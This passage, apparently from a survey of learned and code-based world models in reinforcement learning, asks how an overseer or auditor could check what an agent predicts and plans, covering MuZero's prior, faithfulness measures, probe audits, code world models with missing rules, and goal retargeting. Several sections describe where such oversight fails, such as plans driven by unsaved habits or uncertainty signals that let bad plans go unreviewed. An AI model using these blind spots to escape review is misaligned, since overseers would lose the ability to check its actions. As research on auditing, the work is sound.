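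A further problem could affect versions of MuZero whose models make random predictions. Voelcker and colleagues prove that MuZero's loss can then teach wrong values even when the model is perfect. For example, on a trip when a bridge collapses, the model may happen to predict that the agent reaches the far bank. The loss then pulls the value of the far bank towards the value of a collapse. The original MuZero also avoids this problem, because its model is deterministic.

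Jinke He and colleagues conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. When they tested this in Cart Pole early in training, simulations guided by the prior had smaller prediction errors than simulations that gave all actions equal probability. The prior and the model are therefore hard to separate. The model contributes to the decision, and does so a great deal in Go, but mostly by affecting the choice among options that the prior has already selected.

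That makes the prior a hidden source of decisions. Suppose the delivery robot found the bridge raised on many mornings during training, and its searches led it to go through the park instead. The prior learned to give the bridge road almost no probability. The owner has since replaced the bridge with a tunnel, but the search no longer tries that road. An overseer who reads the search tree will find sensible predictions about the park and nothing about the road to the tunnel. The robot chooses the park because of old searches that nobody saved, and the only remaining trace of them is the low probability the prior gives the other road.

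An auditor can at least detect this by comparing MuZero's final move with the move its prior ranks highest and recording how often they differ. If they almost never do, she should treat the agent as acting by habit, whatever its search tree contains. She can also force the search to spend some simulations on an action that the prior rules out. If the search then gives that action a high value, either the agent has been overlooking a good action or the model is wrong about an unfamiliar one. She would have to test the action in the real environment to find out which.

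The results also matter for attempts to give MuZero a new goal by changing only its reward. As with the robot that had to collect crates, the old prior and value network would still reflect the old goal. Removing the prior would not easily solve this, since search without one failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

Hamrick and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that a better model would not be enough to fix this. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pacman game, then tested them on a different kind of maze with the same goal. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

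## Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel: good scores with inaccurate predictions

MuZero's training loss covers only rewards, values and policies, which may be why its rollouts go wrong after a few steps. Other agents also learn to predict the next latent state, and some learn to predict the next image. Researchers found in 2026 that this extra training often doesn't make the agents' models accurate, at least when the agent observes only images. If it did, an overseer could have both a capable agent and a trustworthy forecast.

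### Three ways to train a world model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a special curriculum. Its world model includes an image decoder trained to reproduce the real images, and it also learns to predict rewards and the next latent state. When Hafner and colleagues blocked some of these training signals, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing images and much less on predicting rewards and values. DreamerV3's latent states should therefore contain a good deal of information that the reward alone wouldn't require.

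DreamerV3 doesn't plan when it acts. During training, it learns a policy and a value function from imagined 16-step rollouts that start from recorded situations. In the real environment, the policy picks every action directly, so an overseer would have no plan to check, as in LeCun's Mode-1. She could run the world model to forecast what the policy will do, but the agent doesn't use that forecast to choose its actions.

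Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent for controlling simulated robots that has no decoder. Its model minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\lambda^t\Big[\big\|z'_t - h(s'_t)\big\|^2 + \ell^r_t + \ell^q_t\Big]$$

over short rollouts. Here $z'_t$ is the predicted latent state, $h(s'_t)$ is what the encoder produces from the observation that really followed, and $\ell^r_t$ and $\ell^q_t$ are the errors in predicted reward and value. The constant $\lambda$ makes later steps count less. Before each action, TD-MPC2 tries out many action sequences in its model, some of them suggested by a policy prior, and keeps adjusting them towards those with the highest predicted reward. It then carries out the first action and plans again, like LeCun's planner.

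LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is based on the predictive architecture that LeCun, a co-author, proposed in 2022. It learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards or image reconstruction, and its main task is to predict the next latent state. Trained on this task alone, the model could make perfect but useless predictions by encoding every image as the same list of numbers. A second loss term prevents this by pushing the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

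The user gives LeWorldModel its goal as a picture. The planner encodes the picture and searches for actions whose final predicted latent state is as close as possible to that encoding. The owner of a delivery robot with this design would only have to supply another photograph to send it to a new address. The goal isn't used in training, so LeWorldModel separates its beliefs from its goal more than the other two do. But it also depends more on its predictions, because it has no policy or value function to help it choose actions.

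### Defining and measuring faithfulness

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested all three systems against a two-part definition. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$. Let $f$ be the environment's true transition rule and $\hat f$ the learned one. The model is faithful if

$$\hat f\big(r(s), a\big) = r\big(f(s,a)\big)$$

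for every state $s$ and action $a$, and if $r$ never gives two different states the same latent state.

The equation requires that when the robot encodes its view of the fork and predicts the result of taking the bridge road, it gets the same numbers as it would by driving down the road and encoding the view from there. An encoder that always produces the same list of numbers would satisfy the equation, so the definition also requires different states to have different encodings.

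This standard is much stricter than value equivalence, because a faithful model can't leave anything out, not even the shop signs. An overseer wouldn't need that much detail. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose tasks so simple that there was little to leave out. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole, it does the same by moving a cart, and in Reacher, it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. Three to six numbers fully describe the true state of each task.

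To measure how nearly a model satisfies the equation, they use *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC. They give the model the start of an episode and the actions that followed, and let it predict $H$ steps ahead without seeing anything more. They then compare its predictions $\hat z$ with the latent states $z$ that the encoder produces from the real observations:

$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum (z_H - \hat z_H)^2}{\sum (z_H - \bar z_H)^2}$$

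The sums run over all episodes and all the numbers in the latent state, and $\bar z_H$ is the average across episodes. LRC is the same as $R^2$, which compares a model's squared errors with the errors from always guessing the average. Suppose one latent number is 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four episodes. Always guessing the average, 5, gives a total squared error of 20. A model that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 has a total of 2, so its LRC is 90%. A model that predicts 8, 6, 4 and 2 has a total of 80 and an LRC of −300%.

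Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider first tested LRC on a planner that used the real CartPole simulator, where they could add errors deliberately. When they added noise to the transitions, probes still recovered the state perfectly, but LRC and reward fell together. When they corrupted the encoder instead, LRC fell sharply while reward sometimes stayed high. A low LRC therefore indicates a problem with the forecast, but it doesn't always mean the agent will perform badly.

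### High reward with poor rollouts

For each task, they trained four copies of each system on images and another four on the true state. They then tested every copy on 1,000 episodes of random actions. These are the average LRC scores for CartPole, ten steps ahead, including a further experiment in which they added the true velocities to the images:

| System | True state | Images | Images and velocities |
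|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve their tasks from images despite these poor rollouts. The clearest case is a version of TD-MPC2 that received a single image and the true velocities. Its LRC thirty steps ahead was 5%, so its predictions were barely better than guessing the average. Yet it earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 earned by the version with the true state.

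Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for reward permits shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks hold predictive information that makes up for a poor transition model. Either would resemble MuZero, whose policy prior can often play well without the search. Prediction errors also matter less in these designs because TD-MPC2 gets a new observation from the real environment after every action, and DreamerV3 doesn't use rollouts when it acts.

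The test may be somewhat unfair to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. They learned from their own attempts at the task, so random actions would often have taken them into unfamiliar situations, whereas half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same kind of random behaviour. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the two agents' inaccurate predictions, because the versions that received the true state predicted the same episodes well.

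Low LRC could also be harmless if the errors affected only latent numbers with no physical meaning. To check, the researchers used probes to translate predicted latent states into cart positions and pole angles. In their CartPole examples, the predictions of all three image-trained systems departed from the real motion within 30 steps, which the researchers equate to 0.6 seconds of simulated time. An overseer relying on such a rollout would be wrong about where the pole was going.

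### Why images make prediction harder

The probes usually read positions accurately, with errors between 0 and 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% of the control's, and were clearly higher for models trained on images than for models trained on the true state. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the encoder has to infer speed from several images. A small error in speed then causes a growing error in position as the rollout continues. Prediction errors were largest when the cart and pole were moving fast.

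Supplying the true velocities at the start of a rollout greatly helped TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. It did not help DreamerV3, possibly because of where the extra information entered its network. It also did not close the gap between learning from images and learning from the true state, so something else about images must also make the dynamics hard to learn.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider isolated this factor by giving the models the complete CartPole state in scrambled form. They passed its five numbers through up to three layers of fixed arithmetic that a person could reverse exactly, so no information was lost. LeWorldModel solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. Its average error in decoded position was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, so an auditor would probably have judged both models readable.

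In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a simulated 3D maze. They built two world models with the same architecture and gave one of them the agent's true position and direction. That model predicted long trips almost perfectly, while the one that worked from images soon became inaccurate. When they trained the image encoder to give neighbouring moments of a trip similar representations, its predictions improved considerably. So the transition network in these models can be good enough, and the problem is the representation it receives from the encoder.

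### Accurate predictions with low reward

On CartPole, LeWorldModel had accurate predictions but low scores, the opposite of the other two. Its ten-step predictions from images were excellent, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Adding the velocities raised its LRC to 99.6% but its reward only to 178. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over 30 steps isn't enough to plan the whole movement.

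Changing how LeWorldModel measures its distance from the goal had already increased its reward. The original planner compares latent states, whereas the changed one decodes each predicted state with a probe and compares positions and angles. Being able to swap goal pictures easily is therefore less useful than it seems. If latent distance is a poor measure of physical distance, the robot may plan well but toward the wrong physical state.

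Researchers had known for some years that good predictions don't guarantee good control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its name. Engineers train a model on one objective, usually the likelihood of the next state, and then use it for another, earning reward. Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to earn more reward. There was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole range of possible states.

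They then took a CartPole model whose planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. An auditor who compared the two models only on recorded data would have preferred the damaged one. Ordinary training doesn't look for such changes, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of damage is common, only that it is possible. But a planner's search can exploit errors in a model, just as it can exploit errors in a cost function.

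Value equivalence allows an agent to plan perfectly with a model whose predictions are false, whereas objective mismatch is when an agent plans badly even though its model's predictions are nearly accurate. Both can happen because accuracy is averaged over many situations, while a plan depends on only a few of them. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys attempts to bring the objectives of prediction and planning together. Lambert and colleagues' own attempt gave more weight to situations near the best route. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best route beforehand.

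The same problem has since appeared in models that generate video. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that researchers often judge these models by how realistic the pictures look, then present them as useful for controlling robots. The paper distinguishes predicting what usually happens next after a given history, $P(o' \mid h)$, from predicting what would happen if someone set the action, $P(o' \mid h, do(a))$. A planner needs the second kind of prediction, and so does an overseer who wants to know what a plan will do.

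A model can score well on recorded data and still be almost useless for comparing actions. Suppose one number in the delivery robot's latent state varies from trip to trip with a variance of 100 because of the street and the traffic. Steering left or right adds or subtracts 1, which contributes a variance of 1. A model that ignores steering still has an $R^2$ of $1 - 1/101$, or 99%, but it predicts the same result for a left turn as for a right turn. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes this as relying on "visual inertia".

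In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training a model so that another network can recover the action from the predicted change. In their tests, error on recorded data didn't predict which models would succeed at their tasks. Success was more closely related to how much the planner lost by relying on the model to choose among its best candidate actions.

### Testing the predicted effect of an action

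Vakalis (2026) measured such effects directly in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*. She began with a simpler measure, which she calls operator error, that compares physical quantities decoded from the model's rollout with the real quantities after the same actions. She applied it to five published versions of TD-MPC2, the largest with 317 million weights, on the task of making the cheetah run.

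The versions with more operator error earned less reward, with a rank correlation of −0.90. With five versions, this means that ranking them by operator error exactly reverses their ranking by reward, except for one neighbouring pair. A random order would match at least this well about 4% of the time. Reward-prediction error was small and nearly the same for all five. The largest version had almost the best reward predictions but the worst operator error, and its performance collapsed, so checking its reward predictions would not have revealed the problem. But the five versions share one training recipe, and Vakalis tested them on one task, so the correlation is only a warning sign.

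Operator error can't tell an auditor whether the latent state lacks the information or the transition model mishandles it. Vakalis therefore designed an audit with three tests, or gates, to separate the two:

1. *Capture.* A probe must be able to read the chosen quantity, such as the cheetah's speed, from latent states that the encoder produces from real observations.
2. *Real effect.* The researcher starts from the same situation several times and varies the action. The probe must be able to detect the difference this makes to the real outcome.
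3. *Propagation.* The model predicts the outcome of each action, and the same probe reads the predicted states. The predicted difference should match the real one.

If the probe fails either of the first two gates, the auditor draws no conclusion about the transition model, because she might otherwise blame the model for a fault in the probe.

Suppose the cheetah would reach a speed of 3.0 after five ordinary steps and 3.2 if it pushed harder with one leg. The real effect of pushing is 0.2. The model predicts speeds of 3.1 and 2.7, both fairly close, but the predicted effect is −0.4. That is wrong by 0.6, while a guess that pushing has no effect would be wrong by only 0.2. The model's squared error is nine times as large, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of −8.

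Three trained LeWorldModel checkpoints produced errors of this kind. The probes read the current speed moderately well, with an $R^2$ between 0.58 and 0.61, and could detect the real effects of the actions. But the model's predicted effects had an $R^2$ between −6.33 and −3.36. A planner would have been more accurate if it had assumed that the actions didn't affect speed.

Overall, the predicted change in the latent state pointed in much the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the part of the change that encodes speed was almost unrelated to the real effect on speed and about twice as large. The overall similarity can be high despite this error if speed accounts for only a small part of the change. For example, suppose the real change is $(10, 1)$, the predicted change is $(10, -2)$, and the second number encodes speed.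 The cosine similarity is 0.96, but the predicted effect on speed has the wrong sign and is twice as large.

LeWorldModel had a lower operator error than TD-MPC2, 0.38 against 0.84. The results are compatible because operator error measures how well a model predicts the outcome, while the matched test measures how well it predicts the difference between outcomes. A model can predict the outcome well without predicting the difference well, because most of what happens to a running cheetah in five steps doesn't depend on one small push.

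### Where the severe failure did not recur

Vakalis repeated the audit on other models and on a second task, and the results varied a lot:

| Task and model | $R^2$ of real effects | $R^2$ of predicted effects | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 of 3 |

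PreJEPA is a similar predictive model with an image encoder pretrained on other images. In Finger Spin, a simulated finger must spin an object. A failure counts as severe if the predictions are reliably worse than guessing no effect. In all eleven cases, the predicted outcomes were less accurate than the same probe's readings of the real outcomes.

PreJEPA avoided the severe failure mainly by predicting that actions have very little effect. Predictions with an $R^2$ near zero are no more accurate than assuming that actions have no effect, so an overseer couldn't use them to compare plans either. The predictions in the two better Finger Spin runs did contain some information about what the actions would do.

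The most dramatic result, LeWorldModel on Cheetah, also comes from the weakest probes, which detected real effects with an $R^2$ of only 0.13 to 0.20. In Finger Spin, where the probes were much better, one run out of three failed severely. Poor probes make the exact figures less reliable, but they don't explain why the predicted effects were so much worse than the real ones. The main probes were also linear, so a more flexible one might find correct information in the predicted states that these missed.

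The audit was often inconclusive. The LeWorldModel checkpoints failed the second gate when Vakalis tested them on a different set of Cheetah situations, and three TD-MPC2 runs failed one of the first two gates in every main test. With DreamerV3, the result depended on where Vakalis probed. The model represents part of each situation as a set of probabilities and then draws a sample from them. The probes could read the chosen quantities from the scores behind those probabilities but not from the sample, so an auditor who probed only the sample, the obvious place to look, would have missed them. Vakalis did not test DreamerV3's predictions about actions.

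Her results show that a readable model can predict actions badly, but not how often this happens in world models generally. They concern five-step effects on one quantity per task, and she didn't show that the errors made any planner choose badly.

### What probes find in game-playing models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports much more encouraging results for two other world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS represents each image as 16 symbols and predicts the next ones, much as a language model predicts text. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise from a random image. Zhang fitted probes to 10,000 frames from each of two Atari games, Breakout and Pong.

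In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position from both IRIS and DIAMOND with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. In Breakout, the $R^2$ for its horizontal position was 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and for its vertical position it was just under 0.6. A more flexible probe usually did only slightly better, so the information is mostly linear. The same probes failed on an untrained network and on raw pixels, which suggests that training made the position easy to recover. MuZero's decoder had lost the ball in Breakout, so a probe for one object can evidently succeed where a picture of the whole screen may not.

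The probes did even better on the paddle and the game score, with results above 0.99. But they did so on raw pixels too, so we can't infer much from those results about what the models learned. In IRIS, most of the information about the ball was already in the prediction network's input. Probes of the part that turns images into symbols gave an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, compared with 0.85 for probes of the prediction network.

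Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses this information. For each quantity, she shifted the model's internal activity in Breakout along the direction a probe had found, and measured how much its predictions of the next symbols changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. Shifts along the direction for the paddle had about 16 times as much effect as shifts along the direction for the ball.

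This is evidence that the directions affect the model's predictions, but it is limited. Zhang measured the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. She also didn't report a control with random directions, which might have produced the same pattern. She tested the effect on the model's predictions but not on the agent's actions, and she ran the test only on IRIS in Breakout.

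*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a harder test. A single edit to the latent state has to change the whole rollout that follows as intended, without further intervention, and pass checks that it hasn't changed other things. The researchers found a set of four directions in which they could make such edits, but the set was specific to the trained copy they examined.

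### Reading the present and predicting an action

Zhang's and Vakalis's findings can both be true, because Zhang tested how readable the latent state is and Vakalis tested the transition model. A latent state can record the present correctly even when the transition model gets the effect of an action wrong. The two also studied different models and tasks.

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on a task in which the agent pushes a block. They used linear probes to read the block's position from the model, and the readings had a correlation of 0.99 with the true position. They also measured the model's prediction error, which rose sharply when an object suddenly moved to another place but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. These are good signs that the model had learned something about how objects behave. But a model can detect that an object has suddenly moved across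 the room without being able to predict how a small push with one leg affects speed.

*PhyLatent* (2026), which modifies LeWorldModel to make physical quantities easier to decode, likewise treats ease of decoding and usefulness for planning as related but different properties. Before trusting a plan, an auditor therefore has to compare its predicted effects with real ones, preferably for the actions she is worried about. This is easy in a simulator because she can restart it. For a robot in a town, she would have to find nearly identical situations, and she can't cause a collision to check a prediction about one.

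### Whether the model's own uncertainty gives a warning

An overseer could save much of this work if there were a signal that showed when the model's predictions were unreliable. A common method is to train several copies of the model and measure how much their predictions disagree. Vakalis found that for PreJEPA, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the real error when the actions resembled those of a trained policy, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. In a later test, the correlation was 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel. Adding a penalty for unfamiliar situations, which had helped with PreJEPA, made the ranking of errors slightly worse for both models.

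*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) found that, in models of the type DreamerV3 uses, the predicted states tended to drift over a long rollout towards regions of the latent space that were familiar from training. The copies agreed more and more there, even as the rollout moved further from what happened. For example, a robot's model might start by predicting an unusual trip over wet leaves and end by predicting an ordinary trip down a dry road. If the overseer sent only uncertain plans to a human, this one could go unreviewed.

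## World models written as computer code

An auditor who reads a latent state depends on a probe or a decoder, and either can be wrong. She would need neither if the world model were an ordinary program with named variables. To find out what it predicts about the bridge, she could read the lines that mention the bridge. Researchers call such a program a *code world model*, and language models can now write one from a description of the environment's rules.

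### How a language model writes one

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games between random players. Gemini wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, award points and detect the end of the game. Their system used every recorded move to test whether the code produced the state that had actually followed. When a test failed, Gemini received the error and wrote a new version, until the code passed every test or Gemini had made 500 attempts. A tree search then used the finished code to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move.

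The experiments covered ten games, including four invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them in training. For the five games without hidden information, Gemini needed an average of 2 to 17 attempts. The resulting agent matched or beat Gemini playing directly in nine of the ten games. However, Gemini often lost because it failed to make a legal move, since the players didn't get a list of legal moves. All 200 of its backgammon losses were such forfeits, so the agent's wins over Gemini are weak evidence of the backgammon model's quality.

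The same tree search with the true rules is a better opponent. In four of the five games without hidden information, the code made no errors on 10,000 test moves. The backgammon code was right on 99.93% of them, but the agent that used it lost 185 of 200 games to the search with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two agents as similarly good, but their detailed results for backgammon contradict this. The cause of the losses isn't clear, but an error rate of seven moves in 10,000 doesn't rule out a serious mistake in the code's version of the rules.

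The method failed on gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 attempts, the code still got fewer than 80% of the test moves right, and the agent forfeited 94% of its games against the search that used the true rules.

### Three questions answered, one left open

A code world model does well on most of the audit. People can read it, and its predictions drive the action because this tree search has no learned policy prior that could decide the move beforehand. The reward is a separate function, so someone can change the goal without retraining anything. Auditors still need to check whether the program represents the world accurately.

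Code also has an advantage in long rollouts, because a program with the right rules stays right at every step, whereas a learned model's errors can build up. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested this in three small simulated worlds, one of them a hospital queue. Their checked programs matched the true rules in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted one step at a time didn't complete any run correctly.

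Schwoebel and colleagues are promoting their own software for building such models, but they acknowledge that their checks certify only that a program runs and respects certain declared constraints, such as that a queue never has a negative length. When a small language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, although none had all the rules right.

### A wall that the test never touched

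Aguilar Martín's *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (August 2026) describes how badly a program can fail after passing a very strict test. The environment is a cart on a straight track. Its state is a position $x$ and a velocity $v$, and the action $a$ is a push between −1 and 1. The rules of movement fit into a few lines of Python:

```python
def step(x, v, a):
    v2 = v + (3*a - 0.3*v) * 0.1
    x2 = x + v2 * 0.1
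    if x2 >= 8.0:
        return 8.0, 0.0
    return x2, v2
```

The two lines beginning with `if` describe a wall at position 8, which stops the cart. The cart starts near 0 and has 80 steps to earn reward. It gets about 0.3 per step at positions of −6 or less and would get about 1 per step at 12 or more, but it can't get past the wall.

A planner with the full program drives left and earns a reward of 17.77. Without the two lines about the wall, the planner predicts that the cart will roll through to the larger reward, but the cart hits the wall and stops. The planner makes the same plan again at every remaining step and ends the episode with a reward of 0.02. Pushing at random earns 0.53 on average, mostly from a few lucky episodes.

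The acceptance test compares the program with the real environment over 40 rollouts of random pushes, 3,200 steps in total. The program must match the environment to within a billionth at every step. But random pushes largely cancel out, so the cart seldom reaches the wall. If the cart never touches it, the programs with and without the wall produce identical outputs, and both pass.

Let $r$ be the probability that one random rollout touches the wall. The chance that $N$ independent rollouts all miss it is

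$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-r)^N.$$

Here $r$ is about 0.0114, so all 40 rollouts miss the wall with probability $0.9886^{40}$, or 63%. Aguilar Martín also ran the whole test 300 times on the program without the wall. The program passed 66.7% of the time, compared with the 66.2% predicted from a separate estimate of $r$.

The same formula works for single steps if they are independent. Suppose a rule applies on one step in 1,000. A test of 1,000 independently chosen steps misses it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 steps, or about 3 million for a rule that applies once in a million steps. Consecutive steps of one rollout are not independent, because a cart that is far from the wall now will still be far from it a moment later. The formula for the cart therefore counts whole rollouts, and its 3,200 steps provide much less protection than 3,200 independent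 steps would.

A stricter test tolerance would not catch the missing wall, because the program is exactly right everywhere else. Planning also makes the omission much more harmful than its rarity suggests. Only about one random rollout in 88 reaches the wall, but a planner using this program drives into it in every episode because the imaginary reward lies behind it.

### What language models did with the missing rule

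Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 and its smaller version write the program. When the description included the wall, every program was correct. When it left the wall out, the result depended on the recorded rollouts. The cart never touched the wall in 20 different sets of rollouts, and all 20 resulting programs omitted the wall, passed the test and led the planner to drive the cart into it.

Both versions of the program fit those recordings equally well, so even a better learner could not have found the wall in them. Any reason to choose the correct version has to come from the description or from prior knowledge. An ordinary linear regression made the same mistake on recordings of this kind. It passed the test but predicted that the cart would go straight through the wall.

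When the recordings did include a collision, the language models wrote the rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts across two tasks, the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop. But they failed in all 156 attempts at a harder task, in which a circular or square patch on a plane stops a moving object. A program can lack a rule even when the recordings contain enough evidence to find it. In one version of the harder task, a simple least-squares fit recovered the circle from all 20 sets of recordings, while GPT-5.4 recovered none, even though it had been told to look for circles.

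These environments were designed to produce the problem, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs in practice. The damage also depends on the planner. A second planner, which rarely simulated the cart going past the wall, lost almost nothing. It was safe only because its search was limited, and that limit could also make it miss a real reward.

### Testing where the planner goes

In a very small world, an auditor can check everything. Aguilar Martín's companion paper on board games, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), reports that a tic-tac-toe program was correct on all 16,167 possible moves from its 5,478 reachable positions.

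For larger worlds, the paper bounds how often a program that passes its tests could still be wrong. If a finished program passes $N$ fresh random games, then with 95% confidence at most about $3/N$ of random games would reveal an error. For forty games, that limit is 7.5%. The bound doesn't cover games between good players, who may reach quite different positions.

One of the games is a small variant of chess in which the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A planner whose world model omitted the rule scored 40.4% against an opponent whose model included it, compared with 49.5% when both models included it.

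Aguilar Martín therefore recommends testing a model on the situations that its planner will seek out. In a game built for the purpose, 2,000 random playthroughs failed to expose the model's error in the final round, because random players almost never survive that long. Replacing one of them with a playthrough by a competent planner exposed it. But that planner had the true rules, and someone auditing a delivery robot has no such planner. The auditor could instead let the robot carry out its plan and compare the result with the model's prediction. This would work well for the cart, which would hit the wall on its first trip and come to no harm. But it is a poor way to discover that the program lacks a rule about how much weight a bridge can bear, because the bridge could collapse under the robot.

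### What a reader can notice

A reviewer who knows about the wall can see in seconds that the cart program leaves it out. If she doesn't know about the wall, she will see a short program with correct physics and no obvious gap. Readable code lets her compare the model with what she knows about the track, but she has to learn about the track from another source.

Reading the code is more useful for finding rules that shouldn't be there than for finding missing ones. Four of the six failed attempts at the cart and pendulum programs had the right stop for the pendulum and a second stop that doesn't exist. Three of these four passed a fresh test and then another 100 random rollouts, because the pendulum never reached the second stop. But that stop is a visible line in the code with a number in it, and a reviewer can ask where the number came from. Standard software tools can also list the parts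 of a program that no test has exercised, which would draw attention to this line but wouldn't reveal a missing rule.

As with value equivalence, an omission that is harmless under one goal can matter under another, so a reviewer has to check the program again whenever the goal changes.

### Whether readable models can grow

Describing a town takes many more variables than the two needed for a cart. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their method to domains whose rules people can write down, and they note that errors can still come from the description and from perception. For example, a delivery robot's program might contain a variable called `bridge_up`, which has to be set from camera images. If a neural network sets it, the auditor again needs probes to examine that network.

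Language models are also worse at writing a coherent world than at writing a program that runs. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well they build working three-dimensional worlds in code, found substantial gaps between the two abilities even in frontier models.

Thane Ruthenis, who argued earlier that a readable world model would be enough to make an AI safe, hopes to produce one that covers the whole world. His *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes compressing a large, varied body of data into a symbolic program with no agent attached. People could then use the program to look for solutions to problems such as AI alignment. He expects reading it to be hard but possible, like learning "a vast complex codebase" and new physics at the same time.

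Ruthenis starts from how people understand complicated things. A biologist understands a body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues and tissues in terms of cells, and each step is simple once she knows the previous ones. He infers that the world has this layered structure too. The shortest complete description of the data would then use the same layers, because it would state each regularity once and reuse it.

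One proposal for keeping the description readable is to measure its length in a language that people know, such as Python. If the best description needs unfamiliar concepts, the program has to define them in Python first, and a chain of short definitions is shorter than a neural network with millions of weights. A reader could follow that chain from familiar terms to new ones.

Large programs can become unreadable too. Byrnes's worry about unlabelled concepts also applies to code, since a variable called `v48213` is no more informative than a number in a latent state. Programmers can work on a large game engine that none of them fully understands, but only because other programmers chose helpful names and divided it into sensible parts. Minimising a program's length does not favour helpful names, and very short programs are often cryptic. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes that practical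 adjustments will deal with it.

He answers the objection that advanced world models must be messy by saying that people can already read their own world models. This is only partly true, as he concedes to some extent. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write down how they do it.

The process doesn't exist yet. Ruthenis thinks the theory of learning a single abstraction is well developed, but he has not yet formalised how a program would recognise the same abstraction in different data, and he has only preliminary ideas about how to divide raw data into useful sets. In 2025 he optimistically estimated that the work would take three to five years.

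An overseer might not have to read the whole program to check one plan. She could have a debugger list the lines that produced the predictions for that plan, and read only those. This would help her find a false rule in a very large program, but to find a missing rule she would still need to know what the agent will encounter when it carries out the plan.

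## The proposal to find an agent's search and change its target

In a code world model, the reward is a separate function, so changing the goal takes one edit. A trained neural network has no such function, but it may still represent its goal in one place. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding that place and overwriting the goal, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". Ruthenis relies on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

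### What retargeting would solve

The proposal makes two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which implies that the network's concepts resemble human ones. The other is that training produces a search inside the network that can work towards many different goals. If both are true, someone with good enough tools could align the network in three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at.
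2. Find the internal search.
3. Rewire the search so that it takes this concept as its goal.

Suppose a delivery robot's network contains a search aimed at getting parcels to front doors, and a concept of crates in back yards. A technician would copy the pattern for that concept into the search's goal input. The robot would then use everything it knows about the town to collect crates.

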